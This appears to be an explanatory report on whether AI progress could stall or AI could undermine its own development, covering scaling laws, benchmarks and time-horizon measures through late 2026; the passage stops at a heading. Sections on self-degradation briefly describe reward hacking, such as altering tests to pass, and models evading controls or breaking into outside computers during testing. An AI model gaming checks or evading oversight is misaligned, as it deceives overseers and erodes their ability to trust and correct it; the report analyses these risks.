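# Whether AI Progress Could Stall or AI Could Undermine Its Own Development: The Evidence

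## What would count as a stall, or as AI degrading its own development?

Artificial intelligence (AI) has improved over the past decade largely because developers trained ever larger models on more data, with more computing power. Researchers disagree about how long that can go on. Some worry that the data, chips, electricity, money or ideas behind the improvement may run short or yield smaller gains. Others worry that AI systems could pass their faults on to later ones, because developers now build new systems partly from text, code and training signals that existing systems produce. Both problems appear in "Plateau", a scenario in *Advanced AI possible futures*, a set of stories from the European think tank CFG. In it, a shortage of data holds models back, and AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with software tools) learn to fool the automated checks on their work instead of learning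 to do the work.

### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day. It is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Training sets the parameters automatically. The model produces an output, and an algorithm measures the error and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced it.

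Before training, staff gather text, images and code from across the internet, delete duplicates and filter out harmful material. In pre-training, the first and broadest stage of training, the model learns to predict text or other data. This stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. The resulting base model has learned a lot about language and the world but is a poor assistant.

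Developers next refine the base model. They may give it worked examples to imitate, and they apply reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model tries a task, receives a score, and is adjusted by the training algorithm towards the attempts that scored well. The score can come from people who compare answers or from a verifier, which is an automatic or formal check such as a test suite or proof checker. If a model writes sixteen versions of a small program and four pass every test, training makes the kind of reasoning behind those four more likely. Nobody has to write example answers, so this works wherever answers are easy to check, especially in mathematics and code. In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a working paper for the OECD, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) expect the fastest progress on such tasks but are uncertain how far the gains will carry over to others.

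A trained model also uses computation each time someone runs it, which researchers call inference compute. Since OpenAI released its o1 series in 2024, developers have trained models to work through a problem in written steps before answering, which takes more computation per question. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share of recent gains to refinement after pre-training and to this extra inference compute. A disappointing pre-training run is therefore weak evidence of a stall, since the same developer may be improving its models quickly through RL or longer reasoning.

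### The four inputs and their diminishing returns

Progress draws on computing power, data, better algorithms and research labour. Computing power divides into training compute, used for a model's final training, and research compute, used for the experiments that lead up to it. Better algorithms raise algorithmic efficiency, which means developers need less computation to reach a given capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) defines algorithmic progress this way. Its central estimate is that the training compute needed for a fixed capability falls about sixfold a year, with a range from no saving to fiftyfold. The estimate depends on how much capability extra computation adds when the methods stay the same, and the three families of Llama language models used to measure this gave different results. Research labour means the people, and increasingly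 the AI systems, who devise and run the experiments. The inputs also depend on one another. Hobbs and colleagues leave open how far algorithms would keep improving if computing power stopped growing.

Increasing a single input, such as computing power, brings steeply diminishing returns. In an example from an older summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, raising the computing budget from $10 million to $100 million lifted the pass rate of AI-written programs from about 65% to about 75%. A billion-dollar version would apparently reach only about 80%, and a trillion-dollar version 90%. Yet the record pass rates at the time were already higher than those figures, because users had found cleverer ways to apply existing models.

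In November 2024 the economist Scott Sumner made the argument on Econlib with an everyday example. He argued that someone who has absorbed ten good economics textbooks will not know ten times as much after a hundred, and he suspected that language models faced the same limit. The blogger Gwern replied below the post that AI developers had known and measured this all along: "There has never been a time in AI where the returns did not diminish." By Gwern's account, it would be news if returns diminished faster than the known curves predict.

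Progress can be steady despite diminishing returns. In an invented example, a model's score rises by 10 points whenever "effective compute", meaning computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, grows tenfold. Each year computing power grows fourfold and efficiency two-and-a-half-fold, so effective compute grows tenfold and the score rises by 10 points.

| Year | Computing power | Algorithmic efficiency | Effective compute | Score | Points per unit of computing power added |
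|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50 | – |
| 1 | 4 | 2.5 | 10 | 60 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 16 | 6.25 | 100 | 70 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 64 | 15.6 | 1,000 | 80 | 0.13 |

Computing power accounts for about six of the ten points gained each year (10 × log₁₀ 4 ≈ 6), and efficiency accounts for the other four. Gaining those six points takes 3 extra units of computing power in the first year, 12 in the second and 48 in the third, so each extra unit adds a quarter as many points as it did the year before. Efficiency also has to rise by a larger amount each year. The score still climbs by ten points a year because both inputs grow by a constant factor each year.

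If computing power stays at 64 units, better methods still add four points a year, but progress slows by more than half. If methods also stop improving, the score stops rising. Keeping the earlier pace would take another 192 units in year 4 and another 768 in year 5. Diminishing returns do not stop progress by themselves, but they make it depend on purchases of computing power that cannot keep multiplying forever.

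### Stall, slowdown, pause and slow adoption

AI progress stalls when the best systems almost stop gaining capability for a lasting period. If they keep gaining capability but more slowly, that is a slowdown. Hobbs and colleagues at the OECD make a similar distinction. In their "Progress Stalls" scenario, capabilities in 2030 are largely the same as in 2025, while in "Progress Slows" they keep improving in smaller steps. Using information up to October 2025, they judged that the evidence could not rule out either scenario, nor could it rule out continued or faster progress. They gave neither scenario a probability.

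A deliberate pause is a decision to stop training, or to hold back a finished model, even though further work might well succeed. The best public scores may then stay flat for months and jump once the developer resumes. A pause lasting years would keep scores as flat as a technical limit would, but it would not show whether more training could improve the models. Outsiders can also mistake secrecy for a lack of progress, because they know little about the systems that AI companies use only internally.

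Slow adoption and poor profits are also distinct from a stall in technical progress. Firms may find little use for a model that is far better than last year's, and use may spread quickly after models stop improving, as Hobbs and colleagues assume in their stall scenario. The UK Government's *AI Scenarios 2030* sorts technical progress into slowed, continued and taken off, and treats adoption as a separate uncertainty. Poor commercial results could still slow technical progress later, because investors may stop paying for larger training runs if customers gain little.

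### Four routes to self-degradation

Self-degradation is harm that AI systems do to the development of later AI systems. The best-known way this can happen is through training data. Developers collect data from the web, where AI-written text is accumulating, and also generate synthetic data on purpose. If each generation of models learns from the previous generation's output, quality or variety can decline, which researchers call model collapse. But training on AI output is not inherently harmful. In distillation, a "student" model learns from the outputs of a stronger "teacher", and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this as a cheap and efficient way to gain capability. Distillation cannot directly advance the frontier because it requires a stronger teacher.

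Rewards can also go wrong. In RL, a model learns whatever earns a high score, and sometimes the easiest way to earn one is reward hacking, which means exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task, for instance by altering the tests that a program has to pass. If the verifier doesn't detect the exploit, training reinforces it, and the developer has used computing power to teach the model to cheat. When another AI system does the scoring, training also reinforces whatever that system rewards by mistake.

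AI systems also work on the research itself. Hobbs and colleagues report that these systems have already produced better algorithms for data centres, chip design and training, but also write insecure code and make things up. A bug in the training software, or a false experimental result that researchers believe, can waste more time than the AI system saved.

Finally, a model's behavior may force its developer to halt training. For example, if the model breaks into outside computers during a test or evades its controls, the company may stop training until it has better safeguards. The developer loses time, even though the data and the training method may be sound. This halt counts as self-degradation as well as a pause because the model's conduct forced it, whereas a halt that a government orders out of concern for jobs is only a pause.

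AI can degrade its own development without causing a stall. If AI tools save a project a month and an AI-written bug delays it by a week, the project is still three weeks ahead. Progress would stop only if the damage offset both the help from AI systems and the growth of every other input.

### How researchers measure capability

A single benchmark, or standard test for AI models, is useful for comparing them only for a short time. Early models score near zero, the best ones soon score near the maximum, and at either extreme the scores no longer separate a good model from a better one. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, addresses this by combining many benchmarks into one score per model. The method comes from education, where examiners have to compare pupils who sat different exams. If enough pupils sat more than one exam, a statistician can estimate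 the difficulty of each exam and the ability of each pupil together.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope that sets how sharply scores change around that difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML's slope is 0.08 and ARC-AGI's is 0.21. A rise in capability from 140 to 150 therefore lifts the expected score from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. Epoch AI fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once, using only benchmark results, not release dates or computing power. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, and it fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

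These numbers are meaningful only in comparison with one another. Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that readers can use them to compare models, and can interpret a change in the trend's slope as faster or slower progress. Developers can raise the index by tuning their models for popular benchmarks, and a single number hides specialisation. For example, Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on one coding benchmark, and worse on one benchmark with images, than their overall capability predicted.

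The time horizon expresses capability in hours of human work. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced it at METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. They paid skilled professionals to do software tasks against the clock. The shortest took seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. One of the longest was an eight-hour job of making a trading simulation run about thirty times faster. AI agents then attempted the same tasks several times each, and the team fitted a curve to their successes, which one can write as:

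probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, β is the steepness of the curve, and h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. If β is 1, the model would succeed 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long as h. Kwa and colleagues did find 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon measures how hard a task is for people, not how long an AI agent works on it, and that agents usually finish several times faster. An eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that AI can do any job for a working day, because the tasks are self-contained and mostly concern software, and the people timed on them were new to each problem. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), by one of the researchers behind the measure, adds that horizons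 for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter.

Time horizons also measure progress unevenly and become unreliable for long tasks. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. The suite has no task longer than 30 hours, and METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. Estimates also depend on the choice of curve. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), reasonable alternatives cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and doubled some 80% horizons.

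### What observations would count

In a stall, scores would stop rising for the best models from several developers, on tests that still contain problems those models fail. Without such problems, scores would level off even if the models kept improving. Gaps in measurement can also make progress look flat, and METR warns that it does not evaluate every notable model.

The line would also have to stay flat for some time. Ho and colleagues simulated a sudden doubling in the pace of progress and could usually detect it within two to three months. On average, their method also raised a false alarm in 38% of simulations in which the pace had not changed. They tested only for speed-ups, but with that much noise, a few flat months would prove little, while a year or more would be much harder to attribute to chance.

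The inputs would then help identify the cause. If developers kept adding computing power, data and staff while scores stayed flat, their methods would have stopped producing gains. If the inputs had levelled off because electricity or money was short, the shortage would be the more likely cause. If companies or governments had ordered a halt, the flat scores would reflect that pause.

Showing that AI is degrading its own development takes a different kind of evidence, because a plateau alone doesn't prove it and rising computing power can hide the damage. Researchers have to compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. To test the effect of training data, they can train two models that differ only in their share of AI-written text. For rewards, the evidence is a training score that keeps rising while the model's results on new, carefully graded tasks do not. To test AI's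 effect on research work, they can randomly assign tasks to people with and without AI tools, then measure both the hours spent and the repairs needed later. For misconduct, the evidence is a developer's own account of which incident stopped which training run, and for how long. Prevention counts too, since a company that keeps bad data out of its models still spends money and time on filters and human reviewers.

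## Has AI progress slowed so far?

Public measures up to late November 2026 show no stall. The two with the longest records, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's time horizon, both show the best models improving faster since 2024 than before. It is less clear how far to trust these measures, because developers know what the tests look like and many of the tests are now too easy for the strongest models.

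### The index and the time horizon

Epoch AI estimates that frontier models gained about 8 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards, though it warns that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. A later Epoch AI estimate puts the pace at 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first of its o1 reasoning models. Non-reasoning models gained only 6 points a year, so the speed-up coincided with the shift to reasoning models. The comparison is a little unfair to non-reasoning models because developers have focused on reasoning models.

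On OpenAI's own version of the index, frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to a Russian news report, iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Epoch AI's public scores rose at nearly the same pace, from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. The difference between 14 and 16.4 points a year is too small to prove a further acceleration. The two rates cover different periods, and the 90% interval for a single model, OpenAI's o3, runs from 145.3 to 148.5.

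The table shows these scores next to METR's 50% time horizon. The horizons for models up to Claude Opus 4.6 are the rounded figures in Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*.

| Model | Date | ECI | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | – | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 40 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | – |
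| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | – | 12 hours (5 to 66) |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | March 2026 | – | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | about a working week (new task suite) |

In January 2026, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, the second version of its task suite. It estimated that the time horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. In March, METR corrected its statistical model, which lowered the horizons of recent AI models by up to 20%. A 20% reduction is about a third of one doubling, so the 89-day estimate was slightly too short, but the trend barely changed.

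METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. The new suite has more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old one, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites the news outlet The Information for the claim that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks about a working week long and that the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, so these headline numbers are third-hand.

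If those numbers are right, progress has been faster than the old trend. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra, who works at METR, calculated that the pace of 2019 to 2025 would have produced a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. A working week is about twice that. The comparison is rough because the suite changed, but a slowdown should have left the newest models below that trend.

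For much of 2026, though, the time horizon could not have revealed a stall. The best models were near or past the 16-hour limit of reliable measurement because the suite had too few long tasks. Time Horizon 1.1 included only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14 in the first version, METR reported. Cotra notes that METR often had to guess how long a person would need for the longest ones. Claude Opus 4.6 then solved some of the hardest tasks, leaving little evidence of the upper limit of its ability. The interval around its estimated time horizon, 5 to 66 hours, includes the estimate of about 6 hours for GPT-5.2, the previous leader, so this measure alone could not rule out that the two models were equally capable. Lee reports that David Rein, a METR researcher, publicly warned that the estimate is very noisy.

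The growth rate is more reliable than any single horizon. On 29 November 2026 the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. METR had averaged the times of people who succeeded and treated the result as exact. Counting failed attempts as well raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between testers would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error that multiplies every horizon by 2.3 does not affect the doubling time, because the ratio between an old model's horizon and a new one's stays the same. An error that grows with task length could still make the doubling time wrong. This could happen if, for example, METR gave its hardest tasks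 to its best human testers, which ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check.

Nguyen and Fithian found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. The horizon in the table rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 40 for o1, mostly within that range, so the tenfold rise exaggerates how much models improved in 2023 and 2024. Each later doubling required models to complete tasks that were harder for AI, so the fast growth since then is better evidence of progress than the earlier jump.

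### Two hard benchmarks

New tests avoid saturation only for a while, and that period has become short even for some of the hardest. When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version, then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated 14 months after its launch.

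ARC-AGI-3 lasted less than half as long. It consists of small interactive games whose rules the player has to discover. People can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported a best AI score of 0.5% at its release in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. It scored 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's features for managing what information the model has available. The foundation treats the lower figure as the fair comparison with other models.

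Under the ECI's formula, a benchmark score can stay near zero for years and then rise quickly while capability grows at a constant rate, so a sudden rise doesn't by itself mean that progress is accelerating. The original ARC-AGI test has a slope of 0.21, which means that going from 10% to 90% requires a gain of about 21 ECI points, or 18 months of progress at 14 points a year. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose faster than this, perhaps because its slope is steeper or because developers worked on the skills it requires.

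Models have not yet reached the top score on some tests. In July 2026, Epoch AI and METR released MirrorCode, a set of very long programming tasks. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, reported that models completed tasks about a week long but could not solve the hardest ones. A stall would be visible on such a test as long as those tasks remain unsolved.

### Flawed tasks and tuned models

A benchmark can also contain mistakes that make progress look slower or faster than it is. SWE-bench Verified asks models to fix 500 real bugs in open-source software and runs tests on each repair. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that its models often failed. At least 59.4% of them, about 82 problems or 16% of the whole set, had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing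 on*. If those tests reject every correct repair, a perfect programmer who has never seen the answers would score about 84%. Scores that level off near 84% would then look like a stall in coding ability when the models had only solved every problem with sound tests.

The audit also found that frontier models had been trained on some of the problems. A model that has memorized the expected repair can pass even a faulty test, so its score may keep rising without any gain in skill. Faulty tests lower scores while memorization raises them, and the score alone doesn't show which effect is larger.

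Mistakes of this kind cannot explain the rise on FrontierMath. When Epoch AI corrected the benchmark in June 2026, it addressed errors in 42% of the problems across all tiers. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to answer correctly, the first score of 5% would have been about 9% of the answerable problems, still far below 97.6%.

Even sound tests measure something narrower than useful work. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), a summary on the site ASCII, reports that human maintainers rejected half of the code changes that passed SWE-bench, because of poor quality or broken project conventions. Witkin makes a similar complaint about the time horizon in *Against the METR graph*. A program has to be able to score every METR task, which excludes most work that calls for taste or a value judgment. The tasks involve no other people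 or agents, and few of them limit the resources a model can use or penalize mistakes. Witkin also objects that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of its peers.

GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI launched on 17 November 2026, may be a recent example of a model whose test scores improved more than its usefulness. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* reports that, in OpenAI's results, it scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, at less than a third of the cost. Yet most of the user feedback that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* was negative. He says the model solves extremely hard problems but often misses what the user wanted, and is very good at producing what an AI grader will reward. His selection of comments is weak evidence, but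 it fits what one would expect from training against automatic scoring.

Tuning models to benchmarks could create a false trend only if developers did it on a large scale. Epoch AI says the ECI draws on more than three dozen benchmarks, and models also improved on tests that did not exist when their predecessors came out. But nearly all of these tests have checkable answers, so the index could rise because developers had become better at training for checkable answers in general, which would be real progress but narrower than the index's name suggests.

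### A measure that is not a test

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of log-perplexity, a measure that doesn't depend on benchmark questions. It measures how badly a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in text held back from its training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. If the figures use natural logarithms, as is usual for this measure, the typical probability a model gave to the correct token rose from 37% to 40%. A model that scored 0.76, equivalent to about 47%, began to produce important mathematical results.

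In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. The ECI rose by more than 24 points in about the same period. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in those years came after pre-training, from RL and longer reasoning. Pre-training alone would therefore have suggested a stall in 2025, even though the models as a whole were still improving. Log-perplexity then improved sharply from GPT-5.3 onwards.

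The record has weaknesses. OpenAI tested its own models on a small amount of held-back text, and it may not have adjusted the scores for a change in how its models divide text into tokens. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it possible. Even so, developers had little reason to tune their models to improve this number, since OpenAI had kept it private until then.

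### Benchmark tasks and laboratory tasks

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, accepts that benchmark scores are rising quickly but denies that performance on real work is keeping up. In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), he compared the benchmark trends with the success rates that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had measured on tasks their own staff gave to AI agents. He calculated that agents fell below 80% success once tasks were longer than about 9 minutes at Google DeepMind and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He had already raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible instructions and for faulty tools.

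Claude Mythos Preview reached an 80% horizon of four hours on METR's tests early in the year. For later models, Naam estimates a benchmark horizon from the ECI, using a rule of thumb that every five-point gain doubles the 80% horizon. His estimates are roughly nine hours, which is 33 times the OpenAI figure, and six hours, which is 41 times the Google figure. The original *AI 2027* scenario, a 2025 forecast in which AI soon takes over AI research, overshoots by more than a hundredfold.

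Part of the gap arises because METR's testers are new to each problem. An expert who already knows the code might finish up to ten times faster. If the full factor of ten applies, Naam's gaps shrink to about threefold and fourfold. A constant gap would also delay progress, not stop it. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so at one doubling every four months, real work would be about 20 months behind the benchmarks.

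Naam's case for a slowdown therefore depends on the growth rate. He argues that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than either *AI 2027* or METR's trend predicted, so the gap is widening. The success rates in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* look more encouraging. Putting them into METR's formula, with typical task lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours for the two groups, roughly shows how both impressions can be right.

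| OpenAI's internal tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The implied 50% horizon doubles about every five months, close to METR's pace, while the 80% horizon barely changes. Agents became much more successful on long tasks, but their reliability on short ones hardly improved. The last row is the least certain because it applies the formula to tasks far shorter than any in the two groups, though its result is close to Naam's own estimate. That result matters in practice because people who can't rely on an agent have to check everything it does.

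These figures should not be read as a clean trend, because OpenAI's staff choose which tasks to hand over and may have changed their choices as the models improved. METR, by contrast, gives every model the same tasks. OpenAI itself gives this caution, according to iXBT. The effect could be large, because success varied from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. If monitoring made up three-quarters of the tasks and serving code the rest, overall success would be about 66%. An even split would lower it to 52% without any change in the agents. The success rate would therefore understate progress if staff handed over more ambitious work, and overstate it if they learned which jobs suit an agent.

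Delegated tasks also differ in kind from benchmark tasks. Lee notes that office work often depends on other people and other tasks, that its goals may change midway, and that colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good. A failure at OpenAI may therefore reflect a vague request or missing context. This difference supports Naam's point that benchmark horizons are a poor guide to how much work a company can delegate today, but it weakens his claim about the rate of improvement, which rests on a few months of data from one company whose mix of tasks could have changed over that time. Google has published figures for only one period, so they cannot show a trend.

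### What the trends exclude

The evidence strongly suggests that public models did not stall between 2023 and the autumn of 2026. Anyone claiming a stall would need another explanation for why a combined index, performance on timed software tasks and new mathematics problems, and OpenAI's internal success rates all rose. These measures share some faults, but memorised answers can't explain why agents did better on their users' own work.

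A slowdown is harder to exclude. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI has a unit that always represents the same amount of progress, as one degree Celsius always represents the same amount of warming. For example, a gain of 14 points a year looks steady on the ECI, but by the rule of thumb that Naam uses, it is also a sevenfold increase in the 80% time horizon every year, which looks like accelerating growth. A third scale could make the same gains appear to shrink. If Lewis is right, claims that progress has sped up or slowed down are always relative to a scale. But a complete stall would be a flat line on any scale, because equally capable models would get the same score.

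The trends are also weak evidence about work that no program can score. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations for its November update, its staff judged none of the designs useful, and that models did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. RL is harder to apply to such work, which includes choosing a research direction. METR has only just added these tasks, so the poor result shows that ability is low, but it will take several more rounds to find out whether it is rising.

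Public scores also miss unreleased models. METR's assessment in November that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled draws on such models. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models alone could support the view that the underlying rate has not changed. Outsiders cannot check the difference between the public and unreleased models because, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports, Anthropic redacted the most important evidence.

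A rising score also doesn't measure the spending and other inputs that went into achieving it. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose analysis Naam cites, find that faster growth in these inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. If so, the pace of progress depends on how long the inputs can keep growing and how much capability each further increase adds.

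## Do larger models, longer training and longer reasoning still pay off?

A developer with more computing power can use it for a larger pre-training run, more RL, or longer reasoning each time someone uses the finished model. All three still improve models, but the increase in compute needed for a given gain varies widely. By one estimate, a gain that requires 100 times as much compute for reasoning would require 10,000 times as much for RL.

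### What a larger pre-training run buys

The best-known scaling law for pre-training relates a model's error to its size and the amount of data it learns from. To find it, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They then fitted this formula to the results:

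L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, the model's average error when it predicts the next token. (OpenAI's log-perplexity record measures the same thing, but on different text, so the numbers aren't comparable.) N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A/N^a is the error from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the error from its limited training data. E is the loss that would remain for an infinitely large model with unlimited data, because nobody can predict exactly how a text will continue. A, B, a and b are constants that set how large the two errors are and how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

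The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. The team's model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so 100 times the compute is enough for ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens.

| | Chinchilla | 100 times the compute | 10,000 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
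| Parameters (N) | 70 billion | 700 billion | 7 trillion |
| Training tokens (D) | 1.4 trillion | 14 trillion | 140 trillion |
| Error from limited size | 0.083 | 0.038 | 0.017 |
| Error from limited training | 0.163 | 0.086 | 0.045 |
| Predicted loss (L) | 1.94 | 1.81 | 1.75 |

The first hundredfold increase lowers the loss by only 6%, which raises the typical probability of the correct token from about 14% to 16%. But it halves the part of the loss that training can remove, from 0.25 to 0.12. The second hundredfold increase halves that part again, so it lowers the loss by half as much as the first, even though it is 100 times larger in absolute terms.

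These constants were slightly wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points from a published chart and refitted the formula. They found that the original software had stopped before reaching the best fit, and that rounding the exponents had added to the error. Their values are E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.348 and b = 0.366. With these values, the loss in the worked example falls from 1.97 to 1.89 instead of from 1.94 to 1.81.

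The two versions differ most when extrapolated to much larger training runs. The original constants predict a loss of 1.814 for the hundredfold run, just below the new fit's lower limit of 1.817. That limit has a standard error of 0.03, about a third of the improvement that the new fit predicts from 100 times the compute. The formula is therefore good evidence that returns diminish smoothly, but it doesn't reliably show exactly how much further the loss can fall.

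The correction did not change the practical advice that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) attributes this nearly constant ratio to the two exponents being almost equal. Developers had previously followed a law that recommended 5.5 times the parameters but only 1.8 times the tokens for each tenfold increase in compute. Chinchilla used the same compute as Gopher, with a quarter of the parameters and about five times the data, and scored over 7 points higher on MMLU, a broad knowledge test. Splitting compute poorly between parameters and data therefore caused part of what might have looked like a limit on larger models.

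*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that twenty tokens per parameter is the best ratio only for minimising loss on a fixed training budget. Developers often train a small model on far more tokens than that because it will be cheap to run for millions of users. When a model has a higher loss than its developer could have achieved, the reason may therefore be commercial.

### Why a small gain in accuracy can matter

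A fall in loss from 1.94 to 1.81 sounds trivial, but small improvements can have large effects on long tasks. Suppose a task has many steps and a single mistake ruins it. If the model gets each step right with probability p, it completes H steps with probability p^H. Setting that equal to a success rate s gives:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) argues that short tests can make progress look slower than it is, because small gains in accuracy per step can greatly lengthen the tasks a model completes. A model with 99% accuracy per step completes a 69-step task half the time. At 99.9%, it completes a 693-step task half the time, because the error rate has fallen to a tenth. Task length keeps doubling as long as the error rate keeps halving, for example from 1% to 0.5% to 0.25%, but each halving adds less to the score on a short test.

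They also tested real models on a deliberately simple task. Each model received a dictionary that matched common words to numbers, then a list of words whose numbers it had to look up and add. Because each model had exact instructions, the test measured only whether it could keep following them. The longest list that each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time was 2,176 words for GPT-5, 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. By the formula, GPT-5's result implies an accuracy of 99.99% per step and Gemini's implies 99.81%, so a difference of 0.18 percentage points corresponds to an eighteenfold difference in length.

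The formula assumes that every step is equally hard and that earlier steps don't affect later ones. Sinha and colleagues found that the second assumption is false for models that answer without reasoning first. When they planted wrong answers in the conversation history, these models, including the larger ones, made more mistakes on later steps, but models that reasoned before answering did not. The formula also assumes that mistakes can't be fixed, but a programmer or an AI agent can run code, see an error and fix it. Correcting mistakes makes real tasks easier than the formula implies, but mistakes that lead to others make them harder. Real work also involves difficulties that adding numbers does not, such as deciding what the steps should be.

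Neither this formula nor the scaling law gives the step accuracy that a particular loss would produce. As a rough illustration, suppose the error rate per step falls in proportion to the part of the loss that training can remove. A hundredfold increase in compute would then only halve the error rate and double the length of tasks a model can complete. Compounding makes small gains in accuracy valuable, but pre-training may still need a lot of compute to produce them.

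### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

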